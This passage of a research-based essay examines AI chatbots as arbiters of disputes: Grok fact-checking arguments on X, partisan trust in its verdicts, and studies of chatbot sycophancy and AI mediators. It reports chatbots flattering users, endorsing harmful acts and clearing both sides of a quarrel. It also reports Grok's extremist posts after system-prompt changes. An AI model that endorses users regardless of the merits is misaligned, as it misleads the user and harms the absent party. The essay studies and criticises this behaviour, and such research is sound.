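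Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 39 likes for each of Grok's replies, against less than one in the study by Mei and colleagues. The Migliarini collection evidently contains more popular threads, but Grok's replies still received about 37 per cent fewer responses than human replies in the same conversation. The researchers suggest that people are willing to question Grok but don't treat it as a social equal.

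With so few views, a typical reply is unlikely to affect public opinion much. It could still affect the dispute itself, since twenty views can easily include both people in the argument and the friends who follow it. View counts also leave out screenshots, which can spread an answer well beyond its thread.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Grok has a competitor on X, an account run by the AI search company Perplexity that users can tag in the same way. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

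This is a little like arbitration in which each party appoints its own arbitrator, but with no third arbitrator to chair the tribunal. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. So if Ana dislikes Grok's verdict on her post, she can ask Perplexity and has some chance of getting the opposite one. Ben would then have little reason to accept Perplexity's verdict if Ana has rejected Grok's.

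Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Republicans, who use Grok more, therefore also get more unfavourable verdicts from it. They may have posted more false claims, and earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern. So the verdicts don't show that the bots are biased, just as the count of ceasefire violations in Sri Lanka didn't show that the monitors were. Users also chose which posts to question, so the figures don't describe everything each side posts.

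### When Grok gets it wrong

People may stop accepting Grok as a neutral third party because it makes mistakes, because they distrust its owner, or because it ruled against them. Any of these can lead to the complaint that "Grok is biased", but each needs a different remedy.

Grok makes mistakes often enough to matter. On a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 per cent of the time, so many of the posts were hard to judge, and not every disagreement was a mistake by Grok. Wack and Warren cite a revised version from September 2026, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. It found that Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, and that they agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. The higher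 figure for Grok may not mean that the bot improved, because it may come from one of the Grok models available to programmers, which the earlier version found did better than the bot on X.

Grok seems to be less accurate during fast-moving events, when people most want a quick answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found Grok's checks inconsistent. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers that year's conflict in the Middle East, found that Grok still sometimes missed manipulated material, but sometimes gave correct answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

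People can use a wrong answer from Grok against an opponent before anyone corrects it. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that users asked Grok about photographs that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted. In one reply, Grok wrongly said the pictures dated from the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. One user accused Newsom of sharing fake photos and, as proof, attached a screenshot of another reply, in which Grok said only that it could not find the exact source.

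The person on the receiving end needs a way to check the answer, and Grok often doesn't provide one. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers included a link or named a source. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Argentina had a similar difficulty with Alexander Haig, who wanted it to make concessions based on a judgement it could not test. Naming a source would not make Grok right, but it would let Ana respond to the source as well as to Grok.

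Error is the easiest of the three problems to correct. Mei and colleagues saw Grok apologise and change its position when it recognised a mistake, such as relying on a source it later judged biased. But a correction deep in a thread may not reach everyone who saw the original answer, and it doesn't change screenshots of that answer.

### The owner's influence

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has publicly disputed its verdicts. In June 2025 a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in American politics since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called this a "major fail", said Grok was repeating the legacy media, and said he was working on it.

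If an arbitrator's employer criticised one of her rulings and promised to fix the problem, the parties to her next case would wonder whether the decision was hers or her employer's. People who ask Grok to settle arguments have the same reason for doubt, whether or not xAI changed anything. A Democrat who loses a later argument can suspect that Musk has adjusted the bot, and a Republican can believe Musk's claim that it had been absorbing left-wing sources.

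Changes to Grok's instructions have given people more concrete reasons for suspicion. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about, in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish these instructions, known as the system prompt, and to review changes to them more strictly.

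In early July, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days the bot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction. It later blamed a separate update, active for about 16 hours, for making the bot more likely to echo users' extremist posts. Mei and colleagues note that backlash to such failures has sometimes led xAI to temporarily disable Grok or some of its features.

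Publishing the prompt let outsiders read the July instruction. But like an arbitrator's disclosure, it is less useful to people who cannot judge what the information means. Few people arguing on X will read a system prompt, and those who do still won't know how xAI trained the model, which also affects its answers. Mei and colleagues think a platform in this position needs to describe the model's views and behaviour more systematically.

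xAI also uses Grok to produce its own account of the facts. PolitiFact reports that Musk described having his team tell Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". The results went into Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopedia, where articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". A user who knows this may find it harder to think of the bot as an outsider to arguments in which Musk has taken a side.

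Users who attacked Grok as a stooge disagreed about whose stooge it was. Some said it served Musk or that X had censored it, while others said left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it. Users whose profiles emphasised patriotism and conservatism were among the most likely to treat it as a stooge or an adversary. Other users tested its independence, for example by asking whether Musk's jokes were funny.

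Even so, people kept using Grok. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts that tagged it in the last week of August 2025, less than two months after the Hitler posts, although a marketing video may have inflated the figure. Heavy use is weak evidence of standing in a dispute, because the person who tags Grok has already decided to rely on it. A more useful measure would be how often the other party accepts Grok's answer, but none of the usage studies recorded that.

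### Experiments on suspected political bias

Renault and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers told participants which model had produced the check, responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

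The result suggests that Grok's name affects how people take its verdicts, but doesn't show why. Participants may have been thinking of Musk, the Hitler posts or a bad answer they had once received. Musk's ownership is a plausible explanation because the split followed party lines, whereas people on both sides could have remembered bad answers.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot leans against their party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT. Most academic economists would have called the belief mistaken, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to change the person's mind without making anything up. Before the conversation, the researchers assigned people at random to one of four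 groups:

- The first group received no information.
- The second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased.
- The third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party.
- The fourth read the same warning, along with facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

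On a scale from 0 to 4, people who received no information moved an average of 1.20 points away from the mistaken belief. Those who read about Altman moved 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23 per cent, and the general warning had no significant effect. People in the Altman group also wrote more, argued more and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

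These results are stronger evidence about political bias than about ownership. Adding Altman increased the effect only from 23 to 28 per cent, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty around either figure. The experiment also did not test an owner who, like Musk, publicly corrects the chatbot's answers. It does, however, show how easily a rival could damage a chatbot's standing. Using only true statements and genuine photographs, the researchers could present the same company as tied to Republicans or to Democrats, depending on the reader.

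A later study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), complicates this picture. The researchers instructed one chatbot to reflect left-leaning views and another to reflect right-leaning views, and let each search only news outlets on its side. The 705 American participants rated how far they trusted a set of political headlines, questioned a bot about each one and then rated the headline again. In the first of two experiments everyone used both bots, and in the second they chose one.

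Even when participants saw the bot as politically opposed to them, it made them trust true headlines more and false ones less. The bot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were far from the participant's own views, where a politically distant bot raised trust by less.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that the chatbot was biased against them before it tried to talk them out of an opinion they held. The study by He and colleagues showed people examples of the outlets each bot would use, but did not call the bots liberal or conservative. Those bots checked headlines that the participants had not written, and nearly always cited several sources. People may accept a fact from a biased source but still resist when it tells them they are wrong.

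An argument on X is closer to the first situation. Ben has publicly asked Grok to check Ana's post in order to show that she is wrong. Ana also has more to lose than anyone in either experiment, since she would have to back down in public. Nobody has yet run the experiment with real opponents in a real thread.

He and colleagues also found that wrong or inconclusive answers from the bots changed people's trust in headlines. A fact-checker can therefore still be believed after a mistake, as long as nobody notices it. So people's trust is a poor measure of accuracy, and Grok's standing could survive many errors and then suffer from one that becomes famous.

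### Verdicts that one side does not want

Even an accurate bot with a trusted owner would disappoint people. In the requests that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4 per cent of them true. If the people asking mostly doubted the posts, Grok told about half of them that their doubts were mistaken. It called the other posts false where the people who wrote them could see it.

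This balance is roughly what the public expects. In a survey of 1,000 American adults in September 2026, the median respondent thought that Grok rated between 45 and 54 per cent of such claims true. But an even split over thousands of posts is no comfort to someone Grok has just ruled against, and it doesn't show that the individual verdicts were right.

The split is also some evidence against sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person addressing it. A bot that always sided with doubters would have called most of the posts false. The evidence is limited, because the question "is this true?" doesn't show which answer the user hopes for, and some people ask only to mock the post's author. Mei and colleagues read many of the threads and saw little sycophancy. Grok often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". This was an impression, not a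 controlled test, but it fits the large number of users who ended up arguing with the bot.

For a third party in a public quarrel, standing firm is better than agreeing with whoever spoke last. If Grok gave in to Ben and then to Ana, its answer would be useless to them, though both could still quote it. But Doreen's mediator in the small-claims case lost her trust by arguing back, and a bot that keeps insisting on its facts can likewise go from judge to opponent. Of the threads in which users criticised Grok, 78 per cent also contained a debate with it.

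Strong partisans would probably see bias even in an accurate answer, as both camps did in the television coverage of Beirut, so xAI can't end these complaints by making Grok more accurate. If it changed Grok whenever a powerful group disliked a verdict, it would make the problem worse, because people who had objected to one answer could then justifiably object to the owner's control over Grok. Musk's response to the answer about political violence carried this risk.

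To separate the causes, a researcher could have independent experts check a set of verdicts, then show the same verdicts to people on both sides of an argument, with and without Grok's name. If the losing side rejected correct verdicts even without the name, they would be objecting to the verdict itself. If acceptance fell only when the name appeared, the cause would be Grok's reputation or its owner. Renault and colleagues varied the name in their experiment, but their participants were not in a dispute with each other.

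### A slower system that needs both sides

X also checks posts through Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and rate each other's. A note appears under a post only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings both find it helpful. A published note therefore has some of the cross-party acceptance that Grok lacks, although it comes from the raters and not necessarily from the two people arguing.

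That requirement makes notes slow and rare. Of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, 3.3 per cent had a visible note, and Grok had given about thirty answers for each of those posts. The typical visible note appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok, which usually replied within about a minute. Grok can also publicly confirm Ana's claim about crime if it is correct, which Community Notes cannot do. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear under posts.

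Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed if X had not introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, notes written, ratings and contributors all fell below that estimate. The estimate depends on earlier trends continuing, and other changes at X could have contributed to the shortfall.

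Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok's answers could include any existing Community Note, and that requests to Grok could alert volunteers to posts that need checking. Ana could then read a note that people from both political camps had approved, and would not have to trust a bot that Ben had called. But most posts have no such note at the time of the argument.

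## Chatbots consulted by one side of a personal quarrel

Ana could at least read what Grok wrote about her post. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner or friend usually do so in private, and the other person may never learn what they told the chatbot or how it answered.

Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*, an American public-radio story from August 2025, describes a more open arrangement. A reporter had quarrelled with David, her boyfriend of less than six months, because she thought he was giving in to anxious thoughts. He agreed to try ChatGPT as a couples' counsellor, and she recorded one of their conversations and uploaded the transcript. ChatGPT suggested that she was carrying a burnout level of emotional labour, which David said felt like a cliché. She asked for a more balanced answer and got much the same one. David asked her why she was credited with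 "clear communication", as if she had chosen the words herself.

David was more involved than most absent partners are. He had agreed to the experiment, ChatGPT had a transcript of what he said, and he saw the answers. But the reporter asked the questions, and the answers improved when she changed what she asked. She told ChatGPT not to cast blame, gave it a message in which David complained that she accused him of not listening, and asked, "What's missing on my end?" She found this reply accurate. Both of them sometimes thought the feedback was objective, but she concluded that ChatGPT could be too quick to take sides.

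Couples can also put their quarrel to a chatbot together. AInauten's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist* summarises the case of Nick Sadler, who wanted to keep a Saturday free and found that his wife had put a short outing on the calendar. He opened ChatGPT's group chat, which lets several people talk to it at once, to settle the argument. In a group chat, his wife can correct his version before the chatbot responds, or at least straight afterwards. But Sadler still brought in the chatbot, and he wanted a ruling.

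In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples who used a chatbot together, participants often described the chatbot as a neutral facilitator. They said it encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings and dwell less on who was right. These couples had volunteered to confide in each other with a chatbot's help, so they may have judged it more favorably than a couple in the middle of a fight would.

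A private chat gives the other person no chance to respond. One young American interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said that people who talk to AI give it "a small snapshot of what's going on with them". Many chatbots also tend to side with the user, but even one that didn't would have only that snapshot to go on.

### How often chatbots endorse the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers on 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole. There, people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts where the voters had judged the poster to be at fault.

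The models reportedly affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the general requests, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so about 87 per cent of the time, a difference of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because of how the researchers had chosen the posts, and the models' rate was 51 per cent. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the combined figure must be an average of differences in points. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

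These rates leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's behaviour. For the median model, they cover only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. Chatbots therefore often avoid a verdict, but when they give one, it usually favours the user.

A chatbot's endorsement of a user can be hard to spot. One user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) notes that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language.

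### What agreement does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, on the side the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a live model set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average difference between people who got endorsing replies and those who got critical ones.

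| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, taking the first step or changing one's behaviour. Half of the participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism. Replies that endorsed the participant were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

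People preferred the model that agreed with them. They trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. According to Stanford, they rated it and the critical model as equally objective.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. It may therefore be hard for a chatbot to stay in a facilitative role during a private chat, because a user who has told only one side may mistake a neutral answer for agreement.

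In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have had no reason to apologise. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so the agreement people received did not depend on the merits of their case, yet it still influenced them. The effects were smallest in these chats, which are also the closest to ordinary use. All participants answered immediately after a single conversation, so their answers don't show whether anyone went on to apologise.

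### Two sides of the same quarrel

Researchers can test whether a chatbot sides with a user on the merits by giving it the same quarrel from the other side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,591 pairs of stories. Each pair consisted of a Reddit post whose author the forum had judged not at fault, and a GPT-4o rewrite of the story as the other person might have told it. The models judged each version separately and could answer only whether the narrator was at fault.

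In one original post, a daughter asked whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had deliberately told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asked whether she was wrong to have told her daughter, after an argument about birth control, that she knew nothing and was "young and stupid". Gemini cleared the daughter and faulted the mother. A model that did the reverse would disagree with the forum but would still be taking one side. GPT-4o cleared them both, so if mother and daughter had each consulted it in private, each could have returned to the argument with a verdict in her favour.

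A model's score is the share of pairs in which it clears both narrators. The average across 11 models was 48 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest scores, at 15 per cent, followed by GPT-5 with 22 and GPT-4o with 40. Several open models scored above 60. Answering by coin toss would clear both narrators a quarter of the time.

Clearing both narrators is not always flattery. A mediator might sincerely think that neither the mother nor the daughter had behaved very badly, but the test did not allow that answer. Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 per cent of the rewritten stories had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the mother's version omits the worst of what she said, a model can reasonably judge her less harshly.

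*ELEPHANT* also tested models on posts rewritten in the third person, so that the models were no longer judging the user. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and that of one large Llama model hardly changed. If the models were mainly flattering the user, the scores should have dropped much further. The models seem to favour whichever account they have heard, much as Cobb and Rifkin argued that mediators favour the first story. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a developer can train a model to flatter less but cannot supply the other side's account.

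### Whether newer models do better

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the paired test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the pairs. Most earlier studies had tested the models through the programming interfaces that developers use, but Klem and Peters also tested the consumer apps, where most people have these conversations.

| Model | Cleared both sides in the consumer app | Cleared both sides through the developer interface |
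|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides about twice as often in their apps as through the developer interface. The apps may include extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but the study could not establish the cause, and DeepSeek cleared both sides much less often in its app. Through the developer interface, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored about the same as or slightly worse than the companies' 2025 models had in the original study, which shows no clear sign of improvement. These figures apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model while the researchers were still collecting answers.

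Longer conversations may make the problem worse. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) put 2,400 requests for romantic advice to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked a short follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Both models, especially GPT-5 Mini, were more likely to accept the user's premises and affirm the user's position in their second answers. The evidence is weak because the study's automated scores often disagreed with its human ones.

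### What the absent partner sees

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate an assistant but becomes involved, for example when a user describes them to it or shows them its output. A partner who is absent from the chat can become involved in both ways.

The user and the other party to the quarrel have good reasons to see the same answer differently. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel to a chatbot, which tells her in measured language that her husband is being avoidant. To her this looks like an outsider's opinion, because the chatbot is not a loyal friend, she did not ask it to take her side, and she never sees the answer it would have given him. To her husband it looks like her own case in a more authoritative voice, because he knows it is based only on her account. He may recognise her phrases in the reply,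 and if he describes the quarrel to the same chatbot, it may well find him blameless too.

In *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré describes a recording of one partner presenting such answers to the other. A woman driving a car questions ChatGPT aloud about her wife, who is sitting beside her, with their two children in the back. She asks it to answer as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT replies that most marriage therapists would probably consider the wife's behaviour unfair and emotionally harmful. When the wife asks not to fight in front of the children, ChatGPT calls this "avoidance through boundaries", and the driver says "see?"

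The wife was present and could speak, but ChatGPT was answering someone else's questions. Several other people told Harrison Dupré that they felt "ganged up on". One woman's husband sent her pages of ChatGPT's text, which she read as defending his perspective. Another woman said her husband quoted ChatGPT in couples counselling when the therapist disagreed with him, and then refused to go back. The therapist, a real third party, may have lost her standing with him because of the chatbot's support, since a counsellor who challenges both partners can look biased to someone used to constant agreement.

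Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people, nearly all of them in the middle of a divorce. They had reason to blame the other spouse, and the article mostly gives only their side, though it also draws on chat logs, recordings and court records. Couples who laughed together at a chatbot's answer would not have come forward. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's girlfriend broke up with him, she used ChatGPT to explain how badly he had behaved. He told the Financial Times that it didn't make him feel too bad, because he didn't think he had been "a rat".

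Sometimes the partner does not know a chatbot is involved. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) calls this a "covert triad", in which one person uses AI to draft messages and interpret the other's behaviour, while the other believes only two people are talking. The paper quotes a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during arguments with his girlfriend. A partner who discovers the chatbot later may wonder which earlier messages were sincere. Halliburton had a similar complaint, having learned only afterwards that its arbitrator had been working on a related case for its opponent.

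These are anecdotes, and there appears to be no published experiment on how the absent person reacts. Cheng's participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, but nobody asked that person to read the chatbot's answer and say whether it was fair. Researchers could test this fairly easily with volunteer couples. One partner would consult a chatbot set up to either endorse or question their side, and the other would read the reply, with or without being told its source.

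### Whether supporting the user is an adviser's job

Lawyers and friends take sides, and people don't expect a lawyer to be fair to the opponent. A chatbot that someone consults in private is arguably in the same position and owes the absent partner nothing. Even-handedness can also do harm. A person whose partner is controlling or violent needs someone to take their account seriously, and being told that there are two sides to every story may put them in danger.

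This defence justifies support, but supporting people does not require telling them they are right. A good lawyer privately points out weaknesses in a client's case, because the client will suffer if the other side finds them first. Loyalty between friends has limits too. In the seven experiments of *Standing on principle*, people read about someone who had to choose between a friend and an acquaintance in a conflict, and they consistently excused siding against the friend on moral grounds. The participants were onlookers, however, and the friend might have been less forgiving.

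A model can also be kind without endorsing what the user did. *FIGS* (2026) criticises three of ELEPHANT's measures because they count appropriate warmth as sycophancy, so a cold reply can score well. The paired test avoids this problem. In Cheng's first experiment, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, while a warm tone made no significant difference. A chatbot could therefore sympathise with someone's distress and still ask what the other person would say.

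An opponent can also allow for a lawyer's bias, because everyone knows whom the lawyer represents, but people tend to take a chatbot's answer as an outside view. Participants in Cheng's experiments called the endorsing models "objective", "fair" and "honest", and endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. This supports the idea that the harm comes from presenting a partisan answer as neutral, although people may have called the answer objective because they liked it.

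Honest labelling would probably solve only part of the problem. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much as a reply attributed to a person. A label such as "based on your account only" might work better because it describes the actual weakness, but the experiments did not test one. Even if it worked no better, it would give the absent partner less to resent.

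Many people say they don't want an advocate. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026), couples resisted the idea of AI feedback on how they communicated, and many preferred something closer to a mediator that would help them understand each other. Cheng's participants, however, rated the model that took their side higher. The couples were imagining a tool that both partners would use, which may explain the difference.

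A chatbot can also give useful private advice without judging anyone. Helping someone word an apology, for example, carries much less risk than ruling on who should apologise. Half of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said AI helped them manage their relationships, for instance by improving how they expressed themselves. Others noticed little change, though one of them said it made her less harsh.

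### Remedies that researchers have tried

Companies train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and *ELEPHANT* found that the preferred answers in several such datasets were more validating and less direct. The ratings come from people in the user's position, not from the person the user is complaining about, so a company can improve its ratings while its product becomes less acceptable to that person.

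The simplest remedies change the model's instructions. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming people even when affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did not help much, because the models applied the instruction to nearly everything or nearly nothing. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives made it less likely to accept the user's version of events, but some users may not want a debate about a painful subject. Stanford reports that even having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

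Changing the model itself has had mixed results. Further training reduced validation and vagueness in a small Llama model, but had little effect on how readily it accepted the user's framing. Models trained to favour particular values did better on the paired test, with a best score of 23 per cent, but they could answer only yes or no. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, still cleared both sides in 49 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

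Users can also ask a better question, as the radio reporter did. Faith Drew, a family therapist she consulted, suggested asking "What is my role in the conflict?" An agreeable chatbot will then tend to help users criticise themselves. Asking this is a sensible habit for anyone who tends to blame others, but it could be a bad one for someone whose partner already blames them for everything.

None of these remedies lets the absent partner answer. The wife whose husband sent her pages of ChatGPT's text told him to stop, but said she would listen if he told her what he had learned in his own words. He would then have to decide which points he believed and defend them, and she could reply to him.

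## AI mediators and arbitrators accepted by both sides

When someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot in private, the other person can't correct the story. An AI system can avoid this problem if both sides agree to use it and each presents its own case. Researchers have begun testing AI mediators that hear from both sides, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, now offers an AI system that drafts rulings.

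### An AI mediator in a quarrel over a jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared an AI mediator with untrained human mediators and with no mediator at all. They recruited 164 Americans to play an online seller in a text chat. A customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other, so they had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

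The AI model GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly because human buyers often stayed too calm to need a mediator. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human and AI mediators had the same instructions, which were to let the two sides work things out if possible and to step in if the talks became hostile, stalled or went off course through a misunderstanding.

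The researchers used another AI model to score the emotion in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Human mediators produced no significant change in either. The drop in negative emotion is small, and the scores behind it are not very reliable. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings matched the model's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, both of which were included in the negative score.

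The AI mediator did not clearly help more people reach a deal. The seller or the buyer walked away in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

It may have helped them reach better deals. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most, and could earn up to $3 extra by getting it. The buyer put 57 points on a refund and 14 on keeping its bad review up. Sellers put an average of 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on having that review removed. The two sides score 53 points between them on these issues if the seller refuses a refund and the review stays, but 87 if the seller pays and the buyer removes the review. Negotiators call the extra points "joint gains".

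The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more the AI mediator outperformed the human ones at finding such gains. This result was marginal (p = 0.056), meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 6 times in 100. The AI also proposed trades at 38 per cent of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. In one message it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical human message just said that both sides would have to compromise. The proposals may explain the better deals, but the experiment did not test that.

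### What the jersey experiment leaves out

Sellers learned which of the other participants were AI only after the dispute was over, so the experiment doesn't show whether people accept a mediator they know is AI. Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their impressions of the system but reported no measure of fairness or trust.

A trade that raises the total can still leave one side worse off. From the refund and the buyer's review alone, the average seller gets 39 points by refusing the trade and 30 by agreeing to it. A mediator who wants the seller to accept has to add something else to the offer, such as an apology. Until then, the proposal may seem to favor the buyer, much as an honest valuation of $35,000 can seem to favor the defendant.

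Hale and Gratch suggest that AI mediation is closer to evaluative mediation because the AI readily proposes solutions. In the Maryland district courts, parties whose mediators offered more of their own opinions and solutions were less satisfied with the outcome months later. A paid role-play with no follow-up could not detect such a delayed reaction.

The mediators could see how both sides had divided their points, another advantage they would lack in practice. A real mediator has to learn the parties' priorities from the parties, who may not reveal them to someone they distrust. So an AI that is good at spotting trades might do much worse in a dispute where neither side is truthful about what it wants.

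Earlier work on AI mediation has the same gap. Hale and Gratch describe a study in which a language model read recorded disputes and wrote what it would have said as mediator. Outside raters preferred its messages to those written by human novices, but the raters had no stake in the disputes.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known earlier experiment did ask people to judge an AI mediator's fairness. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, in small groups that considered issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

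Each member first wrote a private opinion. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by simulating an election. The members then criticised that statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time to those of human mediators, who were ordinary participants rather than professionals. They also rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority views as well as the majority view. The same team got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

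These results are better evidence about standing than the jersey experiment, because the people who judged the system were also the people whose views it summarised. But 56 per cent is a narrow lead over amateur mediators. MIT Technology Review reported that in this comparison the researchers did not explicitly tell participants that an AI was writing statements, although the consent form mentioned algorithms. Some participants may have approved of the statements partly because they didn't know an AI had written them.

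Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot check facts or keep a discussion on topic. If most of a group believes something false, its statement may repeat it. The task was also easier than settling a dispute, since nobody in the groups owed anyone else money, and a member who disliked the final statement lost nothing. The couple and the carpet cleaner could both endorse a statement about honest dealing and still disagree about who should pay the $500.

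### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

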